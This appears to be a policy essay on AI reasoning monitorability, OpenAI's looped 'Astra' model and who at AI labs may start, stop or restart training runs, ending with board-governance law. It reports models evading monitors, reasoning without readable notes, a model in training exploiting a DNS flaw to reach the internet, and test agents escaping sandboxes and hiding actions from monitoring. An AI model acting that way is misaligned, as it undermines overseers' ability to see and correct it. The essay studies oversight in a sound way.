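Korbak and colleagues published their paper in July 2025. They came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several other organisations, and included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They wrote as individuals, so the paper did not bind their employers.

It asked developers to create tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the technical reports that accompany new models), and consider those results when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. A developer might weigh whether to use an architecture without monitorable reasoning, and explain its decision in the system card if it deployed the model. If monitorability fell during training, the developer might go back to an earlier checkpoint.

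These requests leave the decision with the developer. The authors allowed that a company might reasonably accept slightly less monitorability in exchange for a much better-behaved model. They also asked companies to explain a new architecture only once they deployed the model, so a developer could follow the paper fully and tell outsiders nothing until it had finished training.

Developers have made the most progress on measurement. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability broadly, as how well people can use a system's actions, outputs and other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. No single number measures all of this. OpenAI's main score, set out in *Monitoring Monitorability*, multiplies the share of bad cases a monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the bad cases and clears 90% of the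 innocent ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores zero, because it clears none of the innocent ones.

In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets in OpenAI's test suite, along with the code for calculating this score, so other laboratories can now run many of the same tests. It has also become common to measure how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, and its "controllability", or how well it follows instructions about what to put in its reasoning. Low scores on both are reassuring because they mean that the model needs its written reasoning and can't easily tailor it.

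Controllability scores rose quickly. OpenAI first published one in March 2026, for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which controlled its reasoning in only 0.3% of long samples. At that time OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra, measured on shorter samples, followed instructions for controlling its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for the model before that, GPT-5.5 Thinking.

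### The case of Astra

Most outsiders learned of Astra's design from the press. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* first reported it on 1 September 2026, two days before the release. Pachocki replied that the number of consecutive calculation steps in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". A model with as many layers as GPT-4 would reach that limit by running each layer twice. He promised to share more details of the architecture later. Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos* (2026) reported that OpenAI also denied moving towards neuralese.

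On release day, OpenAI stated in its safety overview that Astra's monitorability "has decreased" relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. In the company's tests, Astra could sometimes escape its monitors when testers told it to try. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research that points to the same general weakness. OpenAI stressed that its tests were adversarial and that Astra was better aligned overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. The drop could mean that Astra behaves better or, if the flags depended partly on written reasoning, that its misbehaviour is harder to see.

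The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the change independently. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The best earlier model had managed problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty. AISI also had no data on how often models alter their reasoning in ordinary use without being told to.

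In another independent test, cited by Understanding AI, Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without notes were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. At that ratio, if Fable 5.1 solved 20% of a set of tasks, Astra would solve about 68%.

These results don't show how much of the change the loop caused. A more capable model would probably need fewer notes with any architecture. Pachocki argued that monitoring could become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", but his team's November paper lists architecture among the causes. To separate the loop's effect from that of greater capability, OpenAI would have to compare similar models with and without the loop. Outsiders cannot make that comparison for Astra.

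OpenAI made at least two relevant decisions, and outsiders know far more about its decision to release Astra than about its decision to use recurrent depth. The release went through a formal process with published tests, and the public learned of the lower monitorability on the day of the release. OpenAI probably chose recurrent depth months earlier, before the main training run. It did not say who approved that choice in the safety overview, which does not mention the architecture at all, or in the replies that Kahn quotes. Someone inside OpenAI must have considered the effect on supervision, since the company says that it limited the loop to keep the reasoning legible. But it has not described any review by its Safety Advisory Group or by a board committee.

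Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the press report was accurate, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Many researchers regarded hidden reasoning as taboo, but the 2025 paper did not prohibit it. Astra still writes out reasoning that people can read, so even the paper's request about new architectures may not apply to it. On the public evidence, this was a bypass in the second sense, meaning that no rule required anyone else to review the design.

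Several of the critics Kahn interviewed worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety research group Redwood Research, did not know whether Astra was much less monitorable than earlier models, but he pointed out that OpenAI could now massively increase the recurrence and destroy chain-of-thought monitoring. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have reportedly discussed the technique too, according to Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*. If the technique lowers costs, each company has a commercial reason to follow the others, and it would be harder to give up once they had built on it.

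Staff who object internally are also in a difficult position. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had all co-written the 2025 paper. Balesni wrote that they had been pushing internally for industry-wide commitments to preserve monitorability, and Korbak believed he was dismissed because of his warnings. OpenAI replied that the three had mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute that account. Outsiders cannot determine which side is right, but employees who know about an architecture long before the public does may now hesitate to discuss it with outside experts.

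### Whether lost monitorability can be restored

Some of the loss may be reversible without a new pre-training run. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) started with three test models that had been deliberately trained in ways that made their written reasoning less informative. They rewarded each model for reasoning that carried more information about its own output, and monitorability improved in all three. The method uses no monitor during training, so it avoids training the model to write reasoning that satisfies one. Success on these test models doesn't show that the same training would work on a frontier model that relies on internal loops.

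A developer can also pay for more visible reasoning. According to the Russian business site Инк's summary of OpenAI's research, a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a more powerful one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to check but uses more computing power. The extra cost could be large for a company that answers millions of requests a day, and managers will notice it immediately, while the benefit appears only if the written reasoning reveals something that monitors would otherwise have missed.

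Removing a loop from the architecture is harder because engineers might have to repeat the pre-training run. Until they finished, the company would have to keep using the less monitorable model or go back to an older one.

### Disclosure before adoption

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Astra's release, would give outsiders information earlier. Companies would regularly report how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow, share their evidence about monitorability, and let independent experts check both. They would also publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability. The reports would cover internal prototypes as well as released models, if they were at least as capable as the best public models from six months earlier.

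To report hidden reasoning, companies need a way to measure it. Redwood Research proposes "opaque serial depth", a concept from Google DeepMind researchers that Redwood's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns into a specific procedure. This depth is roughly the length of the longest chain of consecutive calculations a model can perform without producing readable text. Running every layer twice would about double it. If a model could loop indefinitely, the depth would have no fixed limit.

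Measuring depth partly answers the objection that nobody can define the design in question. Every transformer does some hidden reasoning, so a rule against all of it would forbid every current model, but a rule could instead set a maximum depth. But depth measures what an architecture permits, and training determines how much of that depth a model uses. Two models with the same depth could therefore write out very different amounts of their reasoning. Depth also does not fully describe systems in which several agents pass internal numbers to one another.

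The main drawback of disclosure is the risk to trade secrets, since a competitor might learn a good deal from a description of an efficient architecture. Redwood concedes that its plan would reveal some intellectual property. To limit this, a company could publish the depth only as a multiple of that of a well-known open-weight model. Outside evaluators could verify the figure without seeing the architecture, by interviewing staff and giving employees a channel for reporting false statements. The company would still reveal roughly how much looping it uses, but this seems a modest disclosure, since the press revealed more than that about Astra.

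Disclosure would let outside experts object while the company could still change its plans at a tolerable cost, provided the first report came before the large training run. The company could still adopt the design despite their objections. Redwood's plan covers only prototypes that are already fairly capable, so even the first report could come after a substantial investment.

### A monitorability threshold or an agreement on architecture

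Companies could instead agree on a minimum standard. In *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, an online discussion, one participant proposes that laboratories use a model internally only if their monitors can catch it carrying out sabotage, even when testers do their best to bring out its ability to do so unnoticed. The monitors could use any technique, including tools that interpret the model's internal numbers, so a company could adopt hidden reasoning if it also found a way to supervise it.

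A company that failed the test could either improve its monitors or undo the change that caused the failure. This flexibility appeals to people who doubt that written reasoning will remain useful. The standard would also apply to anything that makes models harder to monitor, including training methods and greater capability, so nobody would have to define neuralese.

Another participant objects that the test would come too late. By then a team has spent months on the model, the company wants to use it, and people can keep arguing about whether the testers tried hard enough. The company would probably make a small repair instead of retraining, and declare the problem solved. Tests also cover only the misconduct somebody thought to include, while a model's written reasoning sometimes reveals problems nobody was looking for.

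That participant favours adding an agreement on architecture, under which laboratories would promise not to train neuralese models. They would have to promise this before any of them had invested heavily in the technique. The counterargument is that a company will find it easier to drop a design once it has clear evidence of harm. Before training, opponents of a promising technique have only a prediction to set against the lower costs its supporters cite.

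However, the evidence may be slow to arrive. Suppose the first looped model can solve ten-minute problems without notes, just as a conventional model can. With each generation, the length of problem that models can solve this way grows by 50% for conventional models and doubles for looped ones. After one generation, conventional models can solve 15-minute problems and looped models 20-minute problems, a gap that could be mistaken for ordinary progress. After three generations, the figures are about 34 and 80 minutes, and by then the company has built its tools and later models around the loop.

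Competition could also undermine an agreement, because a laboratory that kept its promise might pay more to serve each customer than a rival that secretly broke it. The participants would therefore need some of the verification that Redwood proposes. Korbak and colleagues also caution that a firm commitment to preserve written reasoning in its present form could rule out training methods that make models safer.

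The chain-of-thought monitoring that such an agreement would protect is also becoming less useful. OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay published three days after Astra's release, that the company's ability to rely on this monitoring is "progressively diminishing", which *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes as a cause for alarm. If ordinary progress will make written reasoning unreliable within a few years anyway, a ban on loops would only delay the loss. That delay could still be very valuable, because tools for reading a model's internal numbers are not yet good enough to replace chain-of-thought monitoring, and OpenAI considers monitorability a core part of its safety cases.

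Disclosure is probably the best first step. It is less burdensome than a ban, and both a threshold and an architecture agreement would need the same measurements. An agreed limit on opaque serial depth could follow, set somewhat above the depth of current models. The limit would be higher for any company that shows independent testers it can supervise a deeper model. Companies would have to check their designs against the limit before the large training run.

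## Who in management can start, stop or restart a training run

An agreed limit on architecture works only if somebody in the company can refuse to start a training run that exceeds it. Developers have published a good deal about what must happen before they release a model, but they seldom say who may start, stop or restart a training run. When OpenAI stopped and restarted training in 2026, its posts attributed each decision to "we".

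### Kinds of authority over a run

Suppose a research lead has the right to propose a large RL run and writes the plan for it. The company's safety group has the right to advise. It can comment on the plan, but the company may go ahead regardless. The chief scientist approves the plan and so has the right to decide. If the run cannot begin without the head of security's signature, he has a veto. An engineer on night duty who may shut the run down without asking anyone has the right to stop it, and a chief executive who can restart it has the right to reverse the shutdown.

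Proposing and advising give people influence, sometimes a lot of it, but not the right to decide. Company statements often blur this distinction, because a developer can truthfully say that its safety staff took part in a decision whether they made it, proposed it or only advised on it. The engineer also has no stop power in the strict sense if the chief executive can restart the run at once or dismiss him.

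It makes sense to let many people stop a training run but only a few restart it. Suppose an alarm suggests a break-in, pausing one job for a day costs $200,000, and a real break-in would cost other people $50 million. Pausing is worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 0.4% chance of being real (200,000 ÷ 50,000,000), and an engineer at any level can judge that. If stopping the whole run cost $20 million a day, the threshold would rise to 40%, and more senior people should be involved in the decision. Before restarting either the job or the run, somebody has to find out what went wrong and whether the repair works, which takes longer and requires more kinds of knowledge.

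### What OpenAI's frameworks settle

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the older of the company's two overlapping policies on severe risks. Under it, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of company leaders from different departments, recommends the safeguards a model needs before deployment. "OpenAI Leadership" can approve or reject those recommendations. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees these decisions and, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), can require measures to reduce risk.

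The recommendations concern deployment, but training is also affected when a model under development reaches the Critical level. OpenAI must then have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Somebody has to judge whether the company has met this condition for continuing.

OpenAI's newer policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, covers internal models only "in some cases", and then only for risks that come from getting around oversight mechanisms. Under that wording, the framework would not require staff to check whether a model used only inside the company could help an employee make a weapon. The *Preparedness Framework* may still cover that case.

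A model within its scope "may be approved for continued development and internal use" if the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. OpenAI does not say there who gives the approval. If the remaining risk is too high, the company will not deploy the model until it has added further safeguards, but no similar sentence requires anyone to stop training it. The written justification for accepting the risk must include the foreseeable changes that would undermine that justification. A later reviewer who obtained this record could learn from it why a run went ahead.

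OpenAI's framework does not identify who may approve further training. It does list who may propose updates to the framework itself, including the SAG, the heads of safety systems and of preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership.

| Decision | Condition in OpenAI's two frameworks | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Remaining risk within acceptable levels; sufficient safeguards for a model at High or above | "OpenAI Leadership", on the SAG's advice |
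| Internal use | Remaining risk within acceptable levels, for models in scope | *Frontier Governance Framework* silent |
| Continuing training | As for internal use; at Critical, sufficient safeguards during development | *Frontier Governance Framework* silent |
| Starting a run | None in the *Frontier Governance Framework* | *Frontier Governance Framework* silent |

No condition is set for starting a run, probably because the method relies on testing and staff cannot test a model before they have a checkpoint. A developer could instead attach duties to its forecast of the model's performance.

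METR found capability thresholds in the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Thresholds set when extra safeguards are due, but somebody still has to judge whether a model has crossed one. The table covers only OpenAI, whose pauses are the best documented, so it does not show who can start, stop or restart a training run at the other four companies.

### From the Hugging Face incident to the August restart

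OpenAI first stopped work in July, immediately after the Hugging Face incident. It wrote in a post on 18 August that it had paused inference (running a model to produce output) by frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. This presumably halted some training too, because in an RL run the model has to attempt a task before it can be rewarded, and that requires inference. Staff soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the workloads one at a time, letting some resume and requiring changes to others.

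OpenAI has not said which rule, if any, it applied in that first stop, but the most likely basis is its incident procedure. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, response teams investigate incidents and act to contain them if necessary. No capability threshold can explain the stop, because OpenAI had rated its earlier models High, which triggers safeguards at deployment, and had not yet reached its finding about Astra.

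A few weeks later, on the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking ability in Astra, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. OpenAI announced the finding the next day and paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. Activities that met them could continue.

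On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and that its largest planned run was still on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time the company had paused aspects of AI development in response to safety concerns.

It is hard to tell whether OpenAI had to pause development of Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the *Preparedness Framework* required the company to slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, whereas Fortune wrote that the policy had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached Critical. The framework itself requires sufficient safeguards during the development of Critical models. Management could meet that requirement by pausing, but perhaps also by training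 more slowly or adding controls while training continued.

OpenAI's explanations don't establish what triggered the pause. In August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote that it had paused for two weeks after the incident to harden its training infrastructure. Neither statement gives the pause's start or end date. If the pause began before 6 August, the Critical finding cannot have triggered it, and management chose to pause when its threshold rules did not require it.

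OpenAI also did not publish the standard the largest run had to meet before it could restart, or say who judged that it had met it. It restarted the run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Some of the evidence it published four days later was encouraging. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to reach forbidden targets 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But the restarted run was meant to produce future versions of Astra, so these results were indirect evidence about that run.

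The clearest authority to pause work that OpenAI described in its August post belongs to its staff. When monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored. It did not explain in the post whether one team can act alone, whether a manager can overrule the teams, or who may let the activity resume.

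### The September pause

The second pause came 23 days after the large run restarted. On 20 September a research model in training exploited a configuration flaw in DNS, the system that translates web names into network addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of a later OpenAI post. This pause was shorter than the one in August but appears to have covered more, because it included evaluation.

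While training was stopped, the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had separately shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Shelving a release leaves the weights intact, so the company can still study the model, train it further or release it later. On the same day, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier RL run continues.

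OpenAI tested its repairs by having teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across isolation boundaries. Staff patched software and tightened the network restrictions. The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. It resumed RL training and internal inference on 1 October.

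The public learned of the restart on 23 October, from OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. For the previous 22 days, people who relied on OpenAI's announcements had good reason to think that training was still on hold. OpenAI had announced the August restart four days after it happened. Nothing suggests that OpenAI broke a rule by waiting, but people outside the company could not object to the restart until they knew about it.

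A day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This matters for the 30-minute rule because staff cannot respond if no alarm is raised. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

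In November OpenAI introduced a faster way to stop research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central service that must authorise every request a research job makes for model output. If a monitoring system determines that a job should stop, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which refuses all further output. If Control Room fails, every request is refused. The 35 seconds run from "a decision to intervene", so they exclude the time taken to notice and judge a problem. Under the August procedure, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and staff then had up to 30 more minutes to rule out a false alarm. Control Room therefore shortens the last and probably the shortest part of the delay, unless the judgement is automated.

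Every research job that involves agents also needs an "approved safety case". This is closer to a rule about starting a training run than anything in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but it covers individual research jobs, not the decision to start a pre-training run. Raj does not say who approves the safety case.

Press reports of the October restart likewise attribute the decision to the company as a whole. The closest to a personal account is a 30 November essay that OpenAI credits to its chief executive, Sam Altman, its president, Greg Brockman, and the company itself. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that the essay presents the September pause as a safety decision made despite a real competitive disadvantage. Altman and Brockman have defended the pause in public, but that doesn't establish that either of them ordered it, or who else could have.

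### Anthropic's pledge and its pauses

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

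A familiar and reasonable argument for the change is that a company pausing alone may lose ground without making the world safer. But the new condition calls for a pause mainly when a developer's lead is large enough that it can pause without losing first place, and not in a close race, when companies are most tempted to take risks.

The episode also shows the importance of the power to rewrite the policy, which lists of who decides what often omit. A pledge to pause limits management only until someone with that power changes it. At OpenAI, the legal department oversees updates to the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Material changes go to the SSC and the board of OpenAI Ireland "for oversight", and OpenAI publishes its justification within 30 days of the update. The public may therefore learn of a weaker rule only after it takes effect.

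Anthropic paused some of its training in 2026. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevent the misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a set of tasks and the tools a model may use on them. A developer can, for instance, withdraw the environments that let a model write attack code and keep training it on mathematics.

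A narrow pause like this is less disruptive than stopping a whole run, so a manager can order one sooner and on weaker evidence. But it depends on someone knowing which environments are dangerous. OpenAI's staff had believed that the systems its agents broke out of were properly isolated, so a list of risky environments drawn up beforehand might have missed some of them. OpenAI's broader pause in September relied less on identifying the dangerous environments in advance.

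InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks, and said it had decided this independently of any safety incidents. The public rarely learns about decisions on when to start a pre-training run. Anthropic slowed down at least twice that year, even though it dropped its pledge to do so in the same year. Without the pledge, outsiders have little basis for predicting the next delay.

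### Whether the pauses show that management review works

The best evidence in favour of management review is that it stopped expensive work more than once. No court or regulator is known to have ordered OpenAI to pause in August or September. The company described "great cost and delays" to its research and gave up a planned release. It kept its largest run on hold after the two-week pause ended, and restarted in October only after trying to break its own defences. These decisions suggest that management cared about more than speed, and a slower outside procedure might have done no better.

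However, the same management set the conditions for restarting, judged whether it had met them and chose when to tell the public. The escape on 20 September also casts doubt on its August review. OpenAI had spent weeks hardening its research environments, and a model in training still got out through a configuration flaw. This suggests that it might have been useful for a second group of people, with no stake in the schedule, to check the work before training resumed. It doesn't prove that the August restart was a mistake, since no review catches everything and OpenAI contained the incident.

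ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general alleges the company puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He also alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". These are one party's claims in a lawsuit. The pauses are some evidence against them, although a company can stop after serious incidents and still take too many risks beforehand.

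Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, wrote an open letter to the SSC, the SAG and another advisory council, titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that internal policies had been developing "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation and that their dismissals had left colleagues unsure what they may discuss with outside experts. They asked OpenAI to set out clear rules. OpenAI disputes their account of why they lost their jobs. Whoever is right, the case shows that management can dismiss the people who advise it on safety. Such staff may well have argued for the pauses, but they have no stop power in the strict sense.

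The 2026 pauses don't show how management would act if stopping did more damage to the company. OpenAI lost two weeks of some RL training in the summer and 11 days in September, and it released its flagship model in between. A six-month pause that let a rival take its customers would test management's willingness to stop much more severely. The most informative evidence would be a case in which the SAG and management disagreed about whether to stop, but OpenAI's posts about the pauses don't describe one. Until such a case comes to light, management deserves credit for stopping when it did, but there is no public basis for relying on it to stop again.

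### The case for leaving these decisions to researchers

Many people inside the companies would say that nobody else is fit to decide. A dangerous agent can do harm in minutes, while directors need days to assemble. The engineers who built a run can often tell a real intrusion from a harmless fault, and an outsider would have to ask them. A large developer also runs many jobs at once. After July, OpenAI reviewed its paused workloads individually, and a committee that had to approve each one would have either delayed the work or given approval without proper review.

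Researchers differ on how fast AI development should go. Korbak and his co-authors write that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. People who work on a model every day may see its dangers sooner than a director who reads a quarterly summary.

The need to act quickly is a convincing reason to skip prior review when stopping a run, and OpenAI's 30-minute rule reflects it. It is a much weaker reason when restarting one. The largest run was on hold for at least the ten days between 18 and 28 August, and the September pause lasted 11 days. Both pauses were long enough to send a short report to a committee and get an answer. Planning a pre-training run takes months, which leaves even more time for review before it starts. A few days of review would not have left a dangerous system running in any of these cases.

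Researchers' expertise is a strong reason to let them propose and advise, but a weaker reason to let them decide alone. An engineer can estimate the chance that an agent will escape from its sandbox. Deciding whether a 1% chance is acceptable also requires judging how much a month's delay matters and how much harm other companies should have to bear, and expertise in training models isn't enough to make those judgements. Experts can also be wrong about their own systems, as OpenAI's engineers were about the unauthorised traffic they saw in May.

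However, a restart rule could backfire by making the company stop runs less often. If a manager who pauses a run loses the right to resume it, she may hesitate to pause, or call the pause "maintenance" to avoid review. Two provisions would reduce this risk. The reviewer could have a fixed period, perhaps five working days, after which management may resume the run unless the reviewer has objected in writing. The rule could also apply automatically after certain events, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission, whatever managers call the stop.

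Small training runs would not need a veto or public disclosure. The engineers who stopped them could restart them the same afternoon and record why. For the largest runs, OpenAI could start by publishing, within a few days of each stop or restart, who made the decision, who advised on it and what condition the run had met. This would be easier to introduce than a new veto, take the company very little work and reveal almost nothing about its technology.

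## What boards know, decide and can reverse

OpenAI didn't say in its posts about its 2026 pauses whether its directors voted on any of them. At most companies, directors wouldn't be expected to vote on such decisions. A board of directors is a group of usually about ten people who hold final legal authority over a company on behalf of its owners. They appoint and can dismiss the chief executive, approve the strategy and the annual budget, and vote on mergers and other very large transactions. Management does nearly everything else. Delaware's corporate statute, which governs OpenAI, Anthropic and most large American companies, allows this because it puts a company's business under the board's direction but doesn't require the directors to run it themselves.

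Directors leave engineering to engineers mainly for practical reasons. Most of them have other jobs and meet perhaps six or eight times a year. A budget expresses every project in money, so a former banker can compare a data centre with an acquisition, but she would need months of study to compare two model architectures. Relying on budgets works well if the main risk is financial. But two training runs with the same budget and similar budget papers can produce models that differ greatly in how well people can monitor them.

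### What Delaware law requires

Delaware courts rarely second-guess a decision that directors actually made. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. A plaintiff who can't overcome that presumption usually loses, however badly the decision turned out. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), directors lost this protection because they approved the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, without reading the sale agreement. The rule would probably protect a board that studied a proper briefing before approving a training run, even if the run ended in disaster.

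Directors also have a duty of oversight, which covers problems they never dealt with. It comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million over allegations that it illegally paid doctors for referring patients. The Delaware Court of Chancery wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings important information to them. Directors breach this duty if they set up no such system, or if they have one and consciously ignore the information it provides. Plaintiffs have to show bad faith, not just carelessness, and for two decades shareholders who sued over this duty almost always lost.

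*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) gave shareholders a better chance of success when they sue directors for failing to oversee a company. Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, managers had known of positive tests for years, but the board had no food-safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety and did not require managers to report such findings. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed, calling food safety "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

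In 2021 the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX had killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that directors had treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. The case later settled for $237.5 million. Both rulings came at an early stage, when a court assumes the facts in the complaint are true, so neither was a final finding against the directors.

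The McDonald's decision of 2023 extended the duty of oversight to officers, the senior executives who run a company. Officers must watch for warning signs in their own areas and report serious ones upwards. At an AI developer, this would oblige the executive in charge of training to tell the chief executive or the board about a serious warning sign in a training run. The court later dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors because they had responded to the warnings about sexual harassment they received.

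### Whether a training run is mission-critical

No court is known to have decided whether this duty covers a dangerous training run, so the answer has to be inferred from the earlier cases. A company that makes only frontier models depends on their safety much as Blue Bell depended on the safety of its ice cream. The comparison is weaker for Google or Meta, where a training run is one of many large risks.

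A plaintiff would also do better if the company had broken a law. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to reach its customers. Although cybersecurity was vital to the business, the claim failed because the shareholders had not shown that the directors let the company break the law or acted in bad faith. Until recently, hardly any law covered the safety of AI training. California now allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published safety framework, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) say in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

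The plaintiff would then have to show bad faith. A board that received no reports on the safety of training would be at the greatest risk of liability. OpenAI's directors have a safety committee, so a claim against them would probably rest on warnings they had ignored. Even the engineers didn't understand the unauthorised traffic of May 2026 until July, and directors can't consciously ignore something nobody has told them about. The directors certainly knew about the break-in at Hugging Face by late July, but when a model escaped again in September, the company stopped training, which is good evidence against bad faith.

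A court would therefore probably treat the safety of training as mission-critical at OpenAI or Anthropic. Directors would have to obtain reports and respond honestly to warnings, but they could do both without ever approving or refusing a training run. Any damages would normally go to the company, long after the event, and outsiders harmed by the model would need another basis for suing.

### What public-benefit status adds

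Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations (PBCs). Directors of a PBC must balance the shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company materially affects and a public benefit named in its charter. They can therefore refuse a profitable training run because it is dangerous. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that this status gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate", and that he knew of no way for the public to sue to enforce the mission. Shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, but generally only if they together hold at least 2% of the shares.

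OpenAI accepted a stricter rule when it restructured in October 2025. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments the state's attorney general obtained. On safety and security issues, the directors of OpenAI's public benefit corporation may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. If a half-finished training run had a safety flaw but would still earn the company $500 million, the directors could not weigh the shareholders' interest in that money when deciding whether to continue.

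The rule applies only to safety and security issues, and Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions it counts as safety and security issues. If management presented restarting a run as a scheduling question, directors might never apply the rule. However, Delaware's attorney general has standing to object from outside the company. Under state law, she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and her office takes the beneficiaries of OpenAI's parent to be "all of humanity".

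### What OpenAI's directors knew in 2022 and 2023

OpenAI's early directors had unusual legal freedom because they governed a nonprofit that controlled the company, and they had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. Yet some of them say they learned of important decisions late or received wrong information about them.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Helen Toner, a director at the time, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had no advance notice and learned of the launch on Twitter. Altman has said he disagrees significantly with her recollection. Management may have thought the launch too minor to mention, because the company had described ChatGPT as a research preview and customers could already use models from the same family. No published rule required management to inform the board or get its approval beforehand, so on Toner's account this was a bypass in the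 second sense, a missing rule.

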